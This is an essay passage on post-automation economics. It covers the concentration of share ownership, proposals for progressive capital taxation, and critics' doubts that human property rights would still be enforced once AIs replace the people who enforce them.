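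About a quarter of Americans have no wealth at all, or owe more than they own. Shares in companies are even more concentrated. If the United States had 100 households and 100 units of publicly traded shares, they would be divided roughly like this:

| Households | Units of shares | Units for each household |
|---|---|---|
| The richest 1 | 54 | 54 |
| The next 9 | 39 | 4.3 |
| The next 40 | 6 | 0.15 |
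| The poorest 50 | 1 | 0.02 |

A household in the poorest half would have about 0.14 units after a sevenfold rise, and no wages. Its main asset, if it has one, is likely to be a house, which does not help produce computers, robots or energy.

Trammell and Patel conclude that, without redistribution, the people who were richest when full automation arrived, or their heirs, would eventually own nearly everything. Within that group, the owners would be those who saved the most and invested for the long run. Poor countries would also stop catching up with rich ones, because their gains have mostly come from putting underused workers to better use.

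Their main remedy is a high, progressive tax on capital, preferably worldwide. They think redistribution should be easier in one respect, because governments would no longer need to let people keep high earnings as a reward for hard work. But investors could more easily move their capital out of reach. If investments earn 5% a year and an investor sends all new money to a low-tax country, it takes about ten years for that country to have twice as much of the investor's capital as the other country. If investments earn 100%, it takes less than a year. A tax haven might soon outgrow the countries that wanted to punish it.

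Zvi cares less about inequality as such. He would be happy to have a thousand times his present wealth even if somebody else owned a galaxy. But he accepts that great wealth tends to become political power, and he points out that people with no capital and no useful labour would depend on charity from governments or rich individuals.

### Whether the titles would still count

All of this assumes that the law keeps protecting what humans own. Zvi lists several assumptions that Trammell and Patel leave unstated, including that humans remain the main owners of capital, can still make sensible investment decisions, and can enforce their claims no matter how large those claims become. He quotes Yudkowsky, who compares relying on such claims to writing "I OWN YOU" on a card and waving it at the sea.

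Kulveit develops the criticism in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* (2026). Owning something often means that a government or company has a row in a database with your name on it. The row matters because somebody is able and willing to enforce your claim. Economists can usually take that enforcement for granted, but he argues that they can't when asking what happens after AIs replace the people who do it. He also expects humans to end up with roughly none of the capital, for the reasons Beren gives.

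Kulveit puts the chance that the essay's central assumptions hold at about 1 in 100. He also warns more generally against models that ignore important questions. If a model assumes the likelier answer to each of ten questions, and each answer has a 60% chance of being right, all ten are right only about 0.6% of the time. But that calculation treats the questions as independent. If humans kept control of the police and the courts, they would probably also keep their property and their ability to tax, so several answers would tend to be right together. The true figure could be much higher than 0.6%, though Kulveit is right that nobody should take these assumptions for granted.

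Trammell and Patel's conclusions are still useful as a forecast of what would happen if human property stayed safe. Even then, most people own so little that they would need someone else's support.

There was a similar argument over whether shares in AI companies might one day buy whole galaxies. *On Owning Galaxies* dismisses the idea as a failure of imagination. One reader replied that property rights could survive, since developers are training AIs to follow a written specification rather than to redistribute the world's wealth. An AI that followed such a specification might well protect existing owners. But shareholders don't write the specification, so their property would depend on what the company's staff, or a government that controlled them, had told the AI to protect.
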